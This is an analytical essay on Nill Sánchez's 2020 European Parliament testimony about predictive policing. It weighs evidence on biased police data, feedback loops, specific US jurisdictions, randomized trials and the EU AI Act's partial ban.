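On February 20, 2020, Nill Sánchez testified in Brussels before the European Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) at a hearing on how police and courts use AI in criminal cases. According to the European Parliament's *MEPs to look into Artificial Intelligence in criminal law on Thursday*, the speakers came from the Council of Europe, a United Nations crime research institute, the EU's fundamental rights agency, the EU's data protection supervisor, universities, think tanks and civil society groups.

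The European Commission had published a white paper on AI the day before, so new rules were already on the agenda. *EP LIBE*, Wahl's short report for a European criminal law journal, describes concerns about facial recognition, including poor data and discrimination against ethnic groups. Nill Sánchez spoke about predictive policing, software that uses past data to estimate where crime may occur, or who may commit it or be its victim.

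The AI Now Institute publicized her testimony the next day in *On the risks and harms of predictive policing* (2020), and two technology sites quoted it at length. She argued that police records show what the police do, not how much crime occurs, and that software trained on those records repeats their bias and may add to it. She also argued that no technical method can clean the records. Predictive policing systems will therefore "never be safe" until governments reform the criminal justice system behind them, as she put it in The Next Web's *Predictive policing systems are flawed because they replicate and amplify racism* (2020).

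### What police records measure

Nill Sánchez said police data reflects "police practices and policies—not actual crime rates," as quoted in Techdirt's *EU Parliament Told Predictive Policing Software Relies On Dirty Data*. Officers have wide discretion over what they record and which crimes they overlook.

She was drawing on a 2019 study by three AI Now colleagues, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* uses "dirty data" to mean police records shaped by corrupt, biased or unlawful practices. Its examples include planted evidence, false reports and manipulated crime statistics. The Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offenses between 2005 and 2012. Records kept honestly also have gaps. The Justice Department estimates that the police hear about fewer than half of violent crimes.

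One objection is that software can leave out the worst records. Drug arrests depend heavily on where officers look, but a burglary report usually comes from the victim. PredPol, which sold one of the best-known programs for predicting where crime will happen, said it used only the type, place and time of crimes and excluded drug offenses and traffic citations.

Richardson and colleagues answer that officers still decide whether to record a call as a crime, that callers have their own prejudices, and that people who distrust the police report less. These are fair points, but they don't show that victims' reports are as skewed as drug arrests, and their own paper cites a National Academies review that treats racial bias in calls to the police as an open question. The phrase "not actual crime rates" therefore seems about right for drug arrests and too strong for car theft.

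### How the records steer patrols

A made-up example illustrates her second step. Districts A and B have equal crime, but the police send 20 patrols a week to A and 10 to B. Each patrol finds one crime on average, so after a week the records show 20 crimes in A and 10 in B. Software that divides the 30 patrols in proportion to the records sends 20 to A and 10 to B again. After ten weeks the totals are 200 and 100. A still looks twice as dangerous as B, and collecting more data this way will not correct the mistake.

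The bias in this example lasts but doesn't grow. It would grow if the software sent every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, because B would then stop producing records. Nill Sánchez warned of both "replicating and amplifying" past misconduct, and a skewed starting record is not enough to amplify it.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out when each of these happens. They modeled the records as colored balls in an urn, with one color per district. The color of the ball drawn determines where an officer goes that day, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of that color goes into the urn. When the districts have equal crime, the long-run share of patrols in district A is a random draw from a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* are the starting numbers of balls of each color. For the example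 above that is Beta(20, 10), with an average of two-thirds and a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so the correct share of one-half is possible but unlikely.

The model does much worse when the districts have different crime rates. If an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11 percent chance in the other, the model ends up sending every patrol to the second. In a test on two Oakland neighborhoods, with estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, the model sent every patrol to the first, which would have received 56.7 percent of them under a proportional split.

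Victims' reports help a lot because they can come from a district that has no patrols. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, accurate reports would eventually bring the split back to half and half in the example with equal crime. For the two Oakland neighborhoods, giving reports and patrol discoveries equal weight produces a split of about 60 percent, close to the correct 56.7 percent. But the formula assumes that reports reflect the true crime rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues also found that PredPol's algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback in simulations with many reported crimes.

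### The 13 jurisdictions

Richardson and colleagues examined whether real systems were using dirty data. They looked for American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while the authorities were documenting corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal police work there. Their evidence of misconduct came from government investigations, court rulings and settlements. They found 13 jurisdictions, including New York, Chicago, Seattle and Ferguson, Missouri, and compared the dates of the misconduct with public information about each system and its data.

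In nine of the 13, police records from the period of misconduct were available to train or inform the software. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive. Nill Sánchez's colleagues concluded that the overlap created "at least some risk" in the nine and a substantial risk in several of them. She told the committee that there was "a high risk" of biased predictions in all nine, a stronger claim than theirs. She also said that all 13 had gone on to build or acquire a system, although Baltimore's city police were still planning theirs.

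Chicago is the strongest case. From 2012 its police used versions of a Strategic Subject List, which scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting or homicide, as victim or offender. Most factors in the score came from arrest records, such as past arrests for drugs, weapons and violence. People can be arrested without being convicted, and federal investigators had found that false police reports led to some wrongful arrests in Chicago. The list covered 398,684 people when it became public in 2017, and 56 percent of the city's Black men under 30 had a score.

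Nill Sánchez said that the list in effect included innocent people whom the police had wrongfully stopped and arrested. That is very likely, though her colleagues didn't trace individual cases. But wrongful arrests can't be the list's only fault, because more than a third of the people on it had never been arrested or been the victim of a crime, and almost 70 percent of that group had a high risk score.

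The evidence from New Orleans is less direct. The city began using Palantir's software in 2012, under a contract that the public and key officials didn't know about. The software used police reports, calls for service and the cards on which officers record street encounters. The Justice Department had found a pattern of unlawful stops and arrests from 2005 to 2011, and Richardson and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had since corrected the records. The people the system identified as likely victims and offenders were mostly young Black men, the group that the police had targeted. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap could have other explanations. The city ended the contract in 2018.

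Maricopa County, Arizona, was the territory of Sheriff Joe Arpaio, whose officers had come up in Nill Sánchez's 2010 article on S.B. 1070. In 2013 a federal court found that the sheriff's office had stopped and detained Latino drivers unconstitutionally. But there is no evidence that the office had a predictive system of its own. Four cities in the county had used or tested one, and at least two of them shared data with the sheriff. Nobody has confirmed that his records reached the software. (Richardson and colleagues introduce Maricopa as one of the nine, yet their appendix marks the evidence there "Unclear.")

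"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" examines the data that may have gone into these systems, not the predictions that came out. Showing that the predictions were biased would have required comparing them with a measure of crime that doesn't depend on the police, such as a survey of victims. The paper covers places chosen because they were known for misconduct, so its finding of nine out of 13 doesn't show how common the problem is among police departments generally.

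The test is missing partly because of secrecy. The first independent analysis of PredPol's actual predictions across the country was possible only because Gizmodo found more than 7 million of them exposed on the open web, according to the AI Incident Database.

### Whether anyone can clean the records

According to The Next Web, Nill Sánchez said that no current technology could solve the problem of dirty data. Ensign and colleagues had already proposed a partial solution. If the police go to one district 90 percent of the time, the software should discard 90 percent of the crimes they discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in the other. This cancels out the extra crimes recorded in a district because it has more patrols. In the example above, it is equivalent to comparing crimes per patrol, which were one in both districts. When they applied the correction to the Oakland data,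 both their own model and PredPol's algorithm settled near the right split.

So her claim is too broad. Software can correct for unequal patrols if someone knows where the patrols went, but it can't tell from an arrest report that the officer planted the drugs. The correction also depends on officers finding crime at its true rate in the districts they visit, and the authors admit it might fail otherwise.

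Richardson and colleagues concentrate on these harder problems. A software company would depend on the police to identify bad records, and police departments have little incentive to look for them. New misconduct can enter live data before anyone notices. A company also cannot adjust for crimes that nobody recorded. Nill Sánchez was right that there was no technical remedy for a department like Chicago's, where officers had filed false reports.

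### The Los Angeles trial

The best evidence against her conclusion comes from a randomized trial. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used data from three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received maps marking 20 small areas to patrol when they had time. An algorithm chose the areas on some days and a human analyst chose them on others, and the officers didn't know which.

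The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests inside the marked areas roughly doubled on the days the algorithm was used, but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5 percent compared with 14.9 percent.

This is evidence that the algorithm did no worse than the analysts, but it doesn't show that either was fair. Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell whether arrests were biased under both conditions. They had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest. The algorithm used only reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and the researchers thought that "pessimism may be warranted" for systems that use arrests or personal information, both of which Chicago's list used.

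The 2015 paper that reported the trial's effect on crime also raises a possible conflict of interest. Brantingham and Mohler helped write it, and several of its authors had a financial stake in PredPol, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*.

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) later studied a large American jurisdiction that changed the list of crimes it fed into PredPol in November 2019. The software kept calculating the old set of patrol areas without sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra patrols. The patrols reduced serious crime by about three incidents per 1,000 marked areas, but they also widened racial disparities in arrests. The disparity grew for serious violent crime because arrests of white people fell. Arrests of Black people for traffic incidents also seem to have risen, though the evidence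 for that is weaker.

These results can both be true, because the Los Angeles trial compared two ways of choosing where to send police, while Jabri compared sending them with not sending them. If extra patrols widen disparities whether software or a person chooses the locations, much of the problem is what officers do when they arrive. Nill Sánchez could make a better argument for police reform from this than from dirty data, because it would apply even if the records were perfect. But predictive software would then seem less of a distinct problem, since a human analyst's map could do the same harm.

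### Reform and impact assessments

Nill Sánchez called predictive policing systems and their data "the offspring of an unjust world," and said that discriminatory policing was endemic in Europe as well as the United States. (Her colleagues' study covered only the United States.) Yet the first step she proposed was a modest one. Agencies considering such a system should begin with an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the public review that AI Now was already recommending. Her version had four parts:

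1. The agency assesses the system's potential effects on fairness, justice and bias.
2. Outsiders review the system in a meaningful way.
3. The public gets notice and a chance to comment.
4. People get stronger legal means to challenge unfair, biased or otherwise harmful effects.

This is hard to reconcile with her demand for reform. If no predictive system can be safe until governments have reformed criminal justice, an agency doesn't need an assessment to know that its own system is unsafe. If an assessment could clear a system before then, "never" is wrong. Calling for an outright ban would have been more consistent, but neither Techdirt nor The Next Web quotes her doing so.

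The best way to reconcile them is to treat the assessment as a way to stop bad systems while reform is still far off. It would have been useful in New Orleans, where public notice alone would have ended the secrecy. The city dropped Palantir soon after the arrangement became known. This works only if someone has the power to reject a system, which Richardson and colleagues asked for. Outside review matters more than self-assessment, because in a self-assessment a department with dirty data would be judging its own records.

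Reform wouldn't be enough by itself either. Richardson and colleagues found that none of the legal agreements they reviewed restricted the use of records from the years of misconduct, so a department could change its conduct completely and still train software on its old arrest records. They wanted future agreements to limit or prohibit such use. This demand is more precise than reforming the whole system, and a court could enforce it.

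### European rules after the hearing

The Parliament returned to the subject in a resolution, *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), which passed on October 6, 2021, by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. Its background materials include the February 2020 hearing, cited without naming any speakers, and a committee visit to the United States that same month.

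Parts of the resolution are close to what Nill Sánchez had said. Members mentioned feedback loops and warned that bias can be inherent in data, "especially when historical data is being used," and tends to increase over time. Researchers had been making these points for years, and nothing connects the wording to her in particular. The members were also more hopeful than she was, and saw "great opportunities" for AI in fighting financial crime, terrorist financing and the online sexual abuse of children.

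Members of the Parliament went further than an impact assessment on prediction itself. The committee's report opposed using AI to predict criminal behavior, according to Fair Trials' *MEPs approve report opposing predictive AI*, and press coverage such as The Next Web's *EU Parliament calls for ban on predictive policing* (2021) described the final vote as a call for a ban. The resolution was not a law. When the EU began negotiating its AI Act, members of the Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed prohibiting police systems for profiling and prediction, and Fair Trials joined 44 other organizations in calling for a ban on predictive policing.

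The EU's AI Act partly bans predictive policing. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. It exempts software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

The word "solely" narrows the prohibition considerably. Chicago officials said they didn't rely on scores alone when deciding whom to watch, and a European police force could say the same. The prohibition also covers only predictions about people, not places, so it generally doesn't apply to software that sends patrols back to the same district, as in the example of A and B.
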